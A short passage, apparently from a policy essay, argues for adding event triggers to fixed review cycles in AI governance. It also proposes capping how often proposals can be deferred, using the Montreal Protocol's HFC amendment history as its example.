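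Adding event triggers to a fixed cycle would also give developers less reason to hold a controversial model until just after a review, because they could no longer count on years without a response.

Drafters could also limit how often the parties may put off a proposal, for instance by requiring a vote at the third meeting that considers it. Under such a rule, the HFC proposals would have reached a vote several years before 2016. They might well have lost, since India, China and Brazil all opposed discussing them, and a defeat could have made the eventual agreement harder to reach.
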